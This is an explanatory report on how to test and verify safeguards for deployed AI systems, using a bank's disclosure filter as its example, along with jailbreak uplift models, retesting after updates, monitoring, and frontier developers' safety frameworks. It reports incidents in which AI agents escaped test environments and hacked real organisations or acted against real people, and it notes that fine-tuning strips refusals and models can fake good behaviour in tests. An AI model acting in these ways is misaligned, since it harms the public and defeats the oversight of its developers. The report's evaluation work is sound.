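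Combining separate results also creates a statistical problem. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several 3/n bounds makes the estimate more pessimistic than the chosen 5% level implies. Suppose the bank tests 100 attempts to get account numbers, 100 to get addresses and 100 to get salaries, without a failure. The bound for each is about 3%, and so is their average. But if real attempts divide equally among the three, the bank can treat the test as 300 trials, with an overall bound of 1%. It still can't claim that the failure rate for salaries alone is below 1%.

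### Setting the threshold before the test

The bank should base its acceptance threshold on its risk tolerance. If the board will tolerate ten disclosures a year and the risk manager expects 1,000 attempted extractions, the threshold is 1%. If there could plausibly be 2,000 attempts, the threshold should be 0.5%, and a test with no disclosures needs about 600 trials to show that the safeguard meets it.

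Testing against a tolerance works only if the tolerance is specific. NIST's report on integrating cybersecurity into enterprise risk management, updated in December 2025, recommends "clear and measurable boundaries" where an organisation can define them. One example in NIST's 2023 guidance on technology risk, which Witte is revising, is a retailer whose regional managers may permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of their customers. The bank's testers could not test against a statement such as "We take customer privacy extremely seriously".

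Before the test, the bank should set the threshold and decide whether it applies to the observed failure rate or to the upper bound, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the result. Three failures in 300 attempts would meet a 1% threshold on the observed rate but not on the upper bound. The upper bound is the better choice, because otherwise one clean attempt would be enough to pass.

The plan should also state the number of trials and the rule for stopping. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 attempts with no failures allowed. If the bank runs that test ten times on fresh questions and files only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. The bank may fix the filter after a failure and test it again, but it should record both tests. The EU's AI Act similarly calls for high-risk systems to be tested against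 metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand.

The test also needs a threshold for wrongful blocking. A filter that blocks every reply has a failure rate of zero, so a test that counts only disclosures would rank it above every useful filter. Most filters of this type score each reply and block those above a cut-off, so engineers under pressure to stop disclosures can lower the cut-off until the test finds none. If the app generates a million harmless replies a year and the filter blocks 1% of them, 10,000 customer questions go unanswered.

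Blocking can also weaken security. Staff who receive hundreds of complaints about missing answers may exempt some types of question from the filter or switch it back to log-only mode. The 2023 guidance that Witte is revising warns that a response to one risk may introduce another, such as when a stricter log-in lowers productivity because users have difficulty with it. The bank should run a sample of ordinary harmless replies through the filter at the same cut-off used for the disclosures, and the filter should have to meet both thresholds.

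### From red-team effort to a decision

So far the bank has only had to count disclosures. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case has a harder problem, because it wants to limit the harm people do with an assistant's help over weeks or months. Its red team measures how long people need to evade the safeguards, but no number of hours is obviously enough. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to turn those hours into an estimate of harm.

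The developer first converts the risk levels in its policy, such as "high", into amounts of expected harm and chooses a limit, T. Experts then estimate how many people a year would seriously attempt to cause the harm, how long they would keep trying, and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, first with no assistant and then with an assistant that answers everything. The annual risk in each case is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success.

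Next, the developer works out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose an attacker has 180 days and would make three requests a day of an assistant without safeguards. The red team's results suggest that getting 180 requests past the safeguards takes 120 days. The attacker therefore needs 60 days to use the answers and 120 days to get them, so 180 days with the safeguarded assistant achieve only what 60 days would have achieved without safeguards. In the paper's notation:

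p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a day, and E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The function p_post gives the chance of success after a given time with the safeguards, and p_pre gives the chance without them.

To see how this leads to a decision, suppose that 50 people a year make an attempt, each gives up after 180 days if they haven't succeeded, and each success causes $10 million in damage.

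| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.05 | $0.5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 1 | $10 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.15 | $1.5 million |

The assistant with safeguards adds $1 million a year to the damage that people would do anyway, and this increase is the uplift. The developer may release the assistant if T is $2 million, but not if T is $500,000.

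The developer must also keep the risk below T after release, when somebody may find a jailbreak that works on every request. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. With their example settings, the estimated risk takes three months to exceed T because attackers still need time to use what they learn, so the developer's one-month deadline for correcting a dangerous deployment would be short enough. Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary.

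### Testing the safety case's assumptions

The authors list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, although a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. In the invented figures, 50 people try whether or not the assistant exists. But an assistant that makes the task look feasible might encourage people who would never have tried. If 100 people tried with the assistant available, the expected damage would be $3 million and the uplift would be $2.5 million. A developer with a limit of $2 million could then no longer release the assistant, even though the red team had found nothing new about the safeguards.

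Another assumption is that attempts are independent. Expected damage is an average, so it can be correct even if attempts succeed or fail together. But if one attacker publishes a jailbreak, many others may succeed in the same month, and the average would not show the small chance of a catastrophic year. A developer concerned about such a year needs to limit its probability as well as the expected damage.

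The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an assistant without safeguards. Real attackers can skip a blocked request and look up the answer elsewhere, which would save them time, so the model could understate the risk. But the red team may fulfil its requests in any order, starting with the easiest, which tends to make the safeguards look weaker than they would to an attacker who needs particular answers at particular stages. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

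The test in the paper's example is designed to resemble real use. The developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests the same day, while experts think a real attacker would benefit from only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three requests that a tester fulfils. Otherwise the result would probably exaggerate the value of a single jailbreak.

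Much of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. The safety case cites "expert assessment" for the claims that the requests are representative and that both the six assumptions and the estimates fed into the model are conservative. The red team may have measured E(r) carefully, but the result also depends on the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they would do, which nobody can measure by running 300 trials. The argument that the language model behaves the same in tests as in use relies partly on the limited ability of language models in early 2025 to fake good behaviour, so a developer would have to justify that claim again for a newer model.

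Clymer and colleagues accept most of this. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but argue that it is generally better than having no model. They also warn that an evaluation with too many conservative choices may "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason. A summary from the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that setting thresholds for safeguard measurements allows transparent decisions about release. This seems right even when the numbers are poor. Critics who think that 100 people would try can change one figure and see whether the decision changes. They couldn't do that with a statement that "the risk is low".

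### What the result does to the register

The bank can use simpler arithmetic, because one reply is enough to disclose a customer's data and there is no long project to slow down. It estimates yearly disclosures by multiplying the number of attempts it expects in a year by the filter's failure rate. For example, it might expect 1,000 attempted extractions and assume that all of them would succeed without the filter.

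| Evidence | Failure rate used | Disclosures a year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is on, but nobody has tested it | 100% | 1,000 |
| 3 failures in 300 attempts | 2.6% | 26 |
| No failures in 300 attempts | 1% | 10 |
| No failures in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row assumes no reduction from the filter, so the register shows the risk without it. The second row includes the reduction that the test supports. If the board tolerates ten disclosures a year, a filter with three failures is an evaluated control but not a verified one, because it has not met the threshold. Reporting "up to about 26 a year, above our tolerance of ten" is still much more useful to the board than "mitigated" or "failed". The board could pay for a better filter, accept the higher figure for six months or withdraw the assistant.

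The figure of 26 disclosures is a cautious estimate of the yearly average, not a maximum. Even if the failure rate is exactly 2.6%, about one year in six would have more than 30. The estimate of 1,000 attempts may also be wrong, and with 5,000 attempts the yearly average rises to about 130 disclosures. The register should therefore record the number of trials, the number of failures and the assumed number of attempts, so that someone else can update the result.

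NIST's guidance on registers allows this but doesn't require it. The 2023 guidance that Witte is revising has a template with fields for likelihood, impact, the type of response, its cost, the owner and the status, but none for a test result. It says that estimates of likelihood and impact should account for "existing and planned controls", which could allow the bank to lower its risk estimate because of a filter it hasn't bought yet. Yet the same passage quotes a federal playbook's warning that "the presence of internal controls does not mean they are necessarily effective". The guidance also acknowledges that organisations usually do little analysis after deploying controls to check whether the risk has fallen to an acceptable level.

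Its clearest support for testing controls before estimating residual risk is in a passage on opportunities, where that analysis comes after the controls are in place and "assessed as effective". Elsewhere, an organisation revises its risk estimate after deciding on its response, and then records the residual risk. A reader could take that to mean that choosing the filter is enough to revise the estimate, without testing it.

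Witte's draft, SP 800-221 Revision 1, may change some of this. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft recognises multiple ways to quantify risk and aims to help organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. The announcement also lists "super intelligence" among the disciplines the guidance covers. Comments are open until 7 December 2026, so the bank has two days left to ask for a field that records whether anyone has tested the control.

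### Whether an untested control deserves any credit

Under the strict rule, an untested control gets no credit. The main argument for the rule is that it gives engineers a reason to test. If the bank can enter a 90% reduction because an engineer thinks the filter is good, a test can cost money and make the figure worse, so the engineer has little reason to run one. Under the strict rule, the register shows 1,000 disclosures until somebody tests the filter, which gives the engineer a strong reason to spend 25 hours on 300 attempts.

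Judgement about safeguards is also unreliable. The 2023 NIST guidance lists overconfidence, including an exaggerated view of one's own ability to handle a threat, as a common bias in risk analysis. The two purpose-built safeguard models did worse on the SafePro benchmark than most people would have guessed.

However, the strict rule puts a number in the register that nobody believes, because the bank's filter almost certainly stops some disclosures. If the register shows 1,000 disclosures for an untested filter and 200 for another risk that the bank has measured, the bank may spend its money on the filter when the other risk is larger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article, makes a related argument about events that have not yet occurred. It concludes that "It is better to be candid than conservative", and warns that using upper 95% bounds to be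 conservative may backfire when they feed into later decisions.

The article recommends Bayesian analysis, in which people state their beliefs before the test and then update them with the results. Suppose one manager thinks the failure rate is about 5% and gives that estimate the weight of 20 trials with one failure. A more sceptical manager thinks it is about 50% and gives that the weight of two trials with one failure. Over 1,000 attempts, the first expects 50 disclosures and the second expects 500. The bank then runs 300 trials and sees no failures. The first manager now has one failure in 320 trials and the second has one in 302, so both expect about three disclosures. If the test had produced three failures, both would expect about 13.

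This example supports partial credit in principle, because each manager's estimate before the test is more believable than 1,000. It also shows that such estimates are of little use, because two reasonable people differ by a factor of ten before the test and their estimates hardly matter after it. If the register uses judgement, the result depends mostly on whom the bank asked, which is often the person who chose the filter.

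The bank would do better to use the two figures for different decisions. When it decides where to spend money, it should use its best estimate, marked as a judgement, with the name of whoever made it. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it should count only the risk reduction that a test supports. NIST's 2025 report has a suitable term for the untested figure, "target residual risk", meaning the level of risk an organisation wants to reach. The bank could enter 50 disclosures as its target and leave 1,000 as its residual risk until someone has run the trials.

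Some controls are hard to test in large numbers. The bank can't stage 300 major data leaks to see how its staff respond, and a handful of drills will produce a very wide bound. The bank has to rely more on judgement there, but it can still run the drills, report how few there were and avoid turning the results into a precise percentage. The output filter isn't one of these controls, because 300 attempts take only 25 hours.

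## When a verified control must be tested again

Suppose the bank spends its 25 hours, the filter stops all 300 attempts, and the risk manager changes the register entry from "mitigated" to "verified". Three weeks later, the supplier updates the model. The filter is no longer a verified control, even though nobody at the bank has changed it, because a verified control must have met its threshold in the version and settings now in use.

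The test still shows how well the filter worked with the old model in the week of the test. It becomes weaker evidence about today's system whenever somebody changes the system or starts using it differently. It would weaken even if the bank kept every setting the same, because attackers keep learning. This is partly why UK AISI recommends regular assessment after release.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

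| Change | What might go wrong | What the bank should test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The assistant words disclosures differently or drafts more of them | The whole filter, using disclosures that the new model drafted |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the bank's own data) | The assistant refuses less often, so the filter has more to catch | How many disclosures the assistant drafts, then the whole filter |
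| New system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions) or filter setting | Replies arrive in a format the filter reads badly, or engineers have raised the cut-off | A small sample, or the whole filter if its mode or cut-off changed |
| New tools or data access | Replies contain data that the filter's rules don't mention, or leave by email | Planted disclosures of the new data, through each new route |
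| New users | People write in other languages and ask other questions | Ordinary questions and attacks typical of the new group |
| Newly published attack | It works immediately on an unchanged filter | The attack and variations on it |
| Incident | The last test missed something | The test plan, then the filter |

An incident casts doubt on the test as well as the filter. One disclosure in a year would not be surprising, since a filter that fails on 1% of 1,000 attempts lets ten through. Three in the first week would be surprising, because the bank expects about 20 attempts a week, and at a 1% failure rate three or more would succeed in only about one week in 1,000. Either the real attempts differ from the testers' attempts or there are far more of them than the bank assumed, and running the same 300 attempts again would not detect either problem.

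Some changes need no retest, or only a partial one. The limit on database access doesn't depend on how the assistant words its replies, so the bank can skip retesting it after a model update. The bank should test the limit again if engineers give the assistant a new tool with its own login to the database.

### The bank's filter after a model update

The bank first has to find out that the model has changed, and it may not if the supplier replaces the model under the same product name. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report from a NIST workshop on AI incidents, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, the bank should require the supplier, by contract, to announce model changes, and should record the exact model version with each test result.

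To retest the filter with the new model, the testers need fresh examples of disclosures, which they can collect by running the new model without the filter on a copy of the system that contains only invented customers. Reusing the planted disclosures from the last test would be quick but could be badly misleading. If the testers based those on the old model's replies, the filter will probably catch them all again, even if it would miss disclosures that the new model words differently. For example, the new model might write "the account ending 1877, in your neighbour's name" where the old one gave the full number.

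They should also count how often the new model drafts a disclosure. Suppose the old model drafted 50 a month and the filter missed 1% of them, so six a year reached customers. If the new model drafts 150 a month and the filter still misses 1%, 18 a year will reach customers, which is above the board's tolerance of ten.

Now suppose the filter fails three times in the new test of 300 attempts. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 2.6%, so the bank hasn't shown that the filter meets the 1% threshold with the new model. The bank has to show this whether or not the update made the filter worse. The failures could be bad luck. If the update had changed nothing, three failures spread at random over the two tests would all fall in the second about one time in eight.

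### Evidence that updates and fine-tuning weaken safeguards

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on how further training affects a model's refusals. In one, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) deliberately trained three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and a Mixtral model on harmful examples. The original models refused unsafe instructions 100% of the time, and the retrained ones about 1%.

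A bank would not do that to its own assistant. A more relevant finding in the same review is that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data also removes part of a model's safety training. That part could be small or large, so the bank can't apply a standard discount to its old result and has to measure the loss. The paper also found that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent, which is a reason to test a fine-tuned model more than once.

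The loss can be hard to notice. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate images, takes models that developers have altered to suppress unsafe content, fine-tunes them on harmless material, and measures how far their safety drifts. In its tests, the models kept producing coherent, high-quality images but "silently" regained unsafe abilities. The size of the effect may not carry over from image models to a bank's chatbot. But if the pattern does carry over, the bank's usual checks after fine-tuning, such as whether the assistant still answers questions about overdrafts correctly, would all pass even though the safeguard had weakened.

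*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. One is that safety training is shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of a reply and a small share of the model's weights. Another is that a safe model's weights lie in a "safe basin", a range in which the model stays safe, and that training for a different task can push them out of it. On either account, nobody needs to intend harm, so the bank still needs to retest even if its training data was harmless.

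The evidence on new versions from a supplier is more mixed. In the FAR.AI tests, Grok 4.5 resisted the expert's biological jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 had, but it did no better in the other four areas. An update may well improve a safeguard, but the bank can't tell from the release notes whether it has improved the one the bank relies on.

### Watching a control between tests

Even if the bank retests the filter promptly, the filter could stop working in the weeks or months between tests. The bank can monitor it in several inexpensive ways, each of which catches different faults.

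A coverage check compares the number of replies the app sent with the number the filter scanned. If the app sent 40,000 replies yesterday and the filter scanned 39,200, 800 went out unchecked, perhaps because they went through the voice channel or the filter ran out of time. The count of sent replies has to come from the app's own records, since the filter's log can't list replies that never reached it.

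Planted test cases show whether the filter still detects disclosures. The bank could have a program send 20 a day through the live system, using invented customers and bank-owned accounts. At a miss rate of 1%, the filter would miss two or more on about one day in 60. At 10%, it would do so on about three days in five, so two misses in a day are a good reason to investigate. The bank should replace the cases regularly, or engineers will end up tuning the filter to them.

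The alert rate, the share of replies that the filter blocks, is harder to interpret. If it falls from five in 1,000 to one in 1,000 after an update, the new model may be drafting fewer disclosures or the filter may be recognising a smaller share of them. Planted cases written in the new model's style would help to show which explanation is right.

To estimate the miss rate on real traffic, staff have to read replies that the filter let through. If one in 20,000 contains a disclosure, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none. Staff will find more disclosures by reading replies for which the assistant retrieved more than one customer's records, but the rate they find will apply only to such replies.

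Finally, customers, staff and outside researchers need a way to report disclosures. Reports are slow and incomplete, because many people won't notice a stranger's data or bother to report it. But they are probably the bank's best chance of learning about a kind of disclosure unlike any of its planted cases.

All of these checks monitor the control rather than the AI system. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), in NIST's report AI 800-4, explain that organisations monitor deployed AI to confirm that it works reliably in real use and to track unforeseen outputs and drift. They say that best practices and validated methods for this are still at an early stage. Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 of the AI RMF also concern monitoring the system in use. A bank that monitored only the system might track response times, complaints and the accuracy of answers. Those figures could easily improve on the day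 the filter failed, because replies would arrive faster and nobody would complain that the filter had blocked a harmless answer.

### NIST's guidance on continuous monitoring

In NIST's security guidance, monitoring of controls is a separate task. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) help organisations build a monitoring programme in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137). They say the programme should give visibility into an organisation's assets, the threats to them and "the effectiveness of deployed security controls". It should also provide continuing assurance that the controls match the organisation's risk tolerance, and the information needed to respond in time if they prove inadequate. For the bank, that would mean comparing the filter's current miss rate with the board's tolerance of ten disclosures a year.

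The matching control in the SP 800-53 catalogue is CA-7. Its text, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, lets the organisation set how often it monitors its chosen metrics and how often it assesses whether its controls are effective. The bank could choose daily coverage checks and a test of 300 attempts every six months. CA-7 also requires the organisation to act on the results and report them to named people. In an older wording, Open Security Architecture's *CA-07 Continuous Monitoring* links this work closely to tracking configuration changes and says it should lead to updates of the security plan, the assessment report and the list of known deficiencies.

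Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.3* quotes NIST's explanation that "continuous" means assessing controls "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based decisions". A yearly test could qualify if nothing relevant changed during the year. It wouldn't be enough for the bank if its supplier updates the model every two months, because the bank has to decide with each update whether to keep letting the assistant search customers' records.

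A monitoring programme can also fail. For example, the bank's planted cases are no use if the alarm goes to an engineer who no longer works there. NIST's companion guide, SP 800-137A, covers how to assess the programme itself.

### What the October 2026 key practices add

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices in October, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

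NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

Three of the recommendations concern evidence that controls work:

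- Before use: organisations should test and red-team control measures with both people and AI systems before deploying them. They should use AI systems for this only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.
- During use: the fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that relying almost entirely on them had become normal among frontier companies.
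- After an incident: the seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume their activity. Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart work, once they know the risks.

NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Even a small change to an agent's permissions is therefore a good reason to test again, since the agent may discover any mistake in it before an engineer does.

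The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and notes that near-misses may reveal weaknesses in controls. The bank should therefore retest a control after a near-miss. A filter that misses a disclosure has failed even if a reviewer happens to catch it and no customer is harmed.

However, the bank shouldn't copy the definition of an incident, because it covers only "uninstructed" actions. The agencies count an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. If a customer tricked the assistant into revealing a stranger's balance, the disclosure might therefore fall outside the definition, but the bank would still need to test its filter again.

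During a cyber evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October. Naming the conditions in advance made it harder to restart early under pressure. A bank that sets such conditions should include a test result among them, because a list of completed changes shows only that the new controls are configured.

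### Expiry dates and event triggers

The bank could test the filter on fixed dates or whenever something changes. Fixed dates are easy to plan and easy for an auditor to check. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to run quarterly tests of the procedures that isolate a misbehaving agent. Testing the bank's filter quarterly, at 25 hours per test, would take 100 hours a year.

If a control is tested only on fixed dates, it can get worse without anyone noticing until the next test. If an update the day after a quarterly test raises the filter's miss rate from 1% to 10%, and the assistant drafts 50 disclosures a month, about 15 reach customers before the next test instead of one or two. A SOC 2 Type 2 report has a similar weakness, since it covers a period that has already ended.

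Event triggers close that gap, but they can require a lot of testing time. With six model updates a year and a new system prompt every week, a full test each time would take 1,450 hours a year. Teams would soon start calling their changes too minor to trigger a test. They would sometimes be right, so the bank needs a shorter test for small changes.

Suppose that after each new prompt the bank runs a small test of 50 attempts, which takes about four hours, and runs the full test if two or more attempts succeed. The small test catches a rise in the failure rate to 10% about 97% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about 26% of the time. If the filter still fails 1% of the time, the small test would trigger an unnecessary full test about 9% of the time. Together with full tests for the six model updates, the small tests would take about 370 hours a year, plus the time for any full tests they trigger.

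The filter can get slightly worse after each of a dozen edits and still pass a small test every time. Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the event, which is difficult when a supplier changes a model without announcing it or attackers share a new method in private. The bank should therefore use triggers and give each result an expiry date, perhaps six months after the last full test. The date can be later for a control like the database limit.

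### When a retest fails or is overdue

A control's status should change without a meeting, under rules the bank wrote before the test. The table assumes 1,000 attempted extractions a year and a tolerance of ten disclosures, as before.

| Result of the retest | Status | Disclosures a year to assume | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 attempts | Verified | 10 | Answer from customers' records |
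| 9 failures in 300 attempts | Evaluated | 52 | Answer general questions only |
| Overdue | Evaluated, for an earlier version | 1,000 | Answer general questions only, after a short grace period |

An overdue test leads to a higher risk figure than a failed one because the failed test still supports some reduction in risk. When the test is overdue, nobody has shown what the filter does with the new model.

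The last column matters more to customers. The bank let the assistant search their records because the filter had passed its test, so it should withdraw that permission when the test result is no longer valid. Without access to the records, the assistant can't reveal what is in them, whether or not the filter still works. Having staff read every reply would keep more of the service running, but that control is also unverified unless the bank has already tested its reviewers with planted errors.

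The bank could also return to the old model if the supplier still offers it. The earlier test result would then apply again, provided the bank also restores the old settings and the result hasn't expired.

Better still, the bank could test the new model before customers use it, so that the filter never loses its verified status. The grace period is for cases where the supplier doesn't allow enough time for that. The bank should set a short period in advance, perhaps two weeks, and never extend it. During that period, the bank could lower the filter's cut-off and accept more wrongful blocking.

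Strict rules may lead engineers to put off a useful update to avoid a retest. A delay would be dangerous if the update fixed a known security hole, so the bank should let them install urgent fixes immediately and test afterwards.

After a failure, the filter should pass a full test with new attempts before the assistant gets its access back. The engineer who made the fix shouldn't be the one who decides whether to restore access. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise restoring an agent after quarantine, and the bank could include someone responsible for the customers' data.

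## How frontier AI developers judge their own safeguards, and who checks them

At the bank, the engineer who fixes the filter shouldn't also decide whether it is good enough. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, do both jobs. They design the safeguards, write the standard for them, run most of the tests and decide whether the results justify a release.

Three of them have published frameworks for that decision: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three are about severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The bank's supplier could follow its framework fully without checking whether its model leaks account numbers, so the bank can't cite the framework as evidence about its filter. The bank can still learn from how these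 companies decide when to rely on a safeguard.

### What a safeguard has to do under each framework

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safeguards must achieve | A catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | They bring severe risks down to an acceptable level |
| Main evidence | A "strong argument" and a Risk Report | A safeguards report | A safety case |
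| Numerical pass mark for a safeguard | None | None | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What the company publishes | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on some models |

None of the three gives a number, so a tester can't say in advance which result would count as a failure. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around the safeguards for long. Two honest reviewers could read the same red-team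 results and disagree about whether the case is strong.

That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following it unilaterally. It plans instead to keep its protections at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters from 2025 that screen what people ask and what the model replies. This is the closest the policy comes to an acceptance threshold, because a tester could run the old and new filters against the same attacks. It would be a poor threshold for the bank, though, because a new filter that stops as many leaks as the old one is good enough only if the old one was, and attackers have had more than a year to improve.

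By the time its models could automate AI research, Anthropic aims to have a red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. A company that met this goal would have better grounds for trusting its own tests when they find no jailbreaks.

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and in May 2026 still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company's safeguards reports are meant to document how effective the protections are and to form the basis for approving new models. But OpenAI has promised to test its safeguards without saying how much testing is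 enough. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Since the 2025 versions of its framework, Google has required a governance body to approve a safety case before general release. The April 2026 revision tightened the rules in two ways, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google now starts a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches the "critical" level that used to trigger one. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which takes a level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. A standard that specifies the attacker is easier to test than one that requires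 a strong argument, although Google would still need to choose how often that attacker may succeed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also take their rivals' actions into account. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press report from the time of the update, describes a clause that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards.

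There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since the world may not be safer if a cautious company stops while careless ones continue. But the clauses change how much risk the company accepts without changing how well its safeguards work. If the bank raised its tolerance from 10 disclosures a year to 50 because a competitor's app leaks more, the bank's filter would still stop the same number of leaks.

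### The ASL-3 protections and what replaced them

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a test that a safeguard could fail. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

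In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The company published a report setting out how it had met the standard. Three of the criteria for releasing a model to the public show how the standard worked:

| Criterion in the 2025 policy | Evidence from Anthropic | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
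| Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Red-teaming of the classifiers and a bug bounty | What success rate counts as "highly unlikely" |
| Several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses | Classifiers, monitoring, and access controls for trusted users whom the classifiers exempt | Whether the layers tend to miss the same attacks |
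| The company finds and fixes successful attacks promptly | Bug bounty, threat intelligence and a process for responding | How fast the process works in a real emergency |

This was the right kind of evidence, because people had tried to defeat the safeguards as a real attacker would. It made the classifiers an evaluated control but not a verified one, because the criterion set no numerical threshold.

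On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees would be capable of stealing the model. These reasons may well be right, but when a developer changes a threshold a week before the result, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or adjusting it for convenience. Google's revision a year later instead added protection against insiders.

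The security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating for chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". During those months, Anthropic had assessed this risk on the assumption that its classifiers were doing more than they were. Red-teaming can't find such a gap if the testers attack only where the classifiers are running, but a coverage check like the bank's might find one in a day.

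Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, no longer lists the safeguards required for future models. Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify the argument a developer should make. It still calls the protections on its current models ASL-3. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do, and it separates the steps it expects to take alone from its recommendations for the industry.

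*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a public exchange about this change. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point about lists of required safeguards, since a safeguard can become obsolete while it is still compulsory. But an argument is easier to reinterpret than a list, and a company can keep its methods flexible and still state which red-team result would make it withdraw the argument.

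Other parts of the policy have become stricter since February. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction. In July, however, Anthropic weakened its promise to share the fully unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share that report with at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

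### Why a low risk doesn't verify a control

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR assessed one of Anthropic's main conclusions. The review, from October 2026, examined the conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

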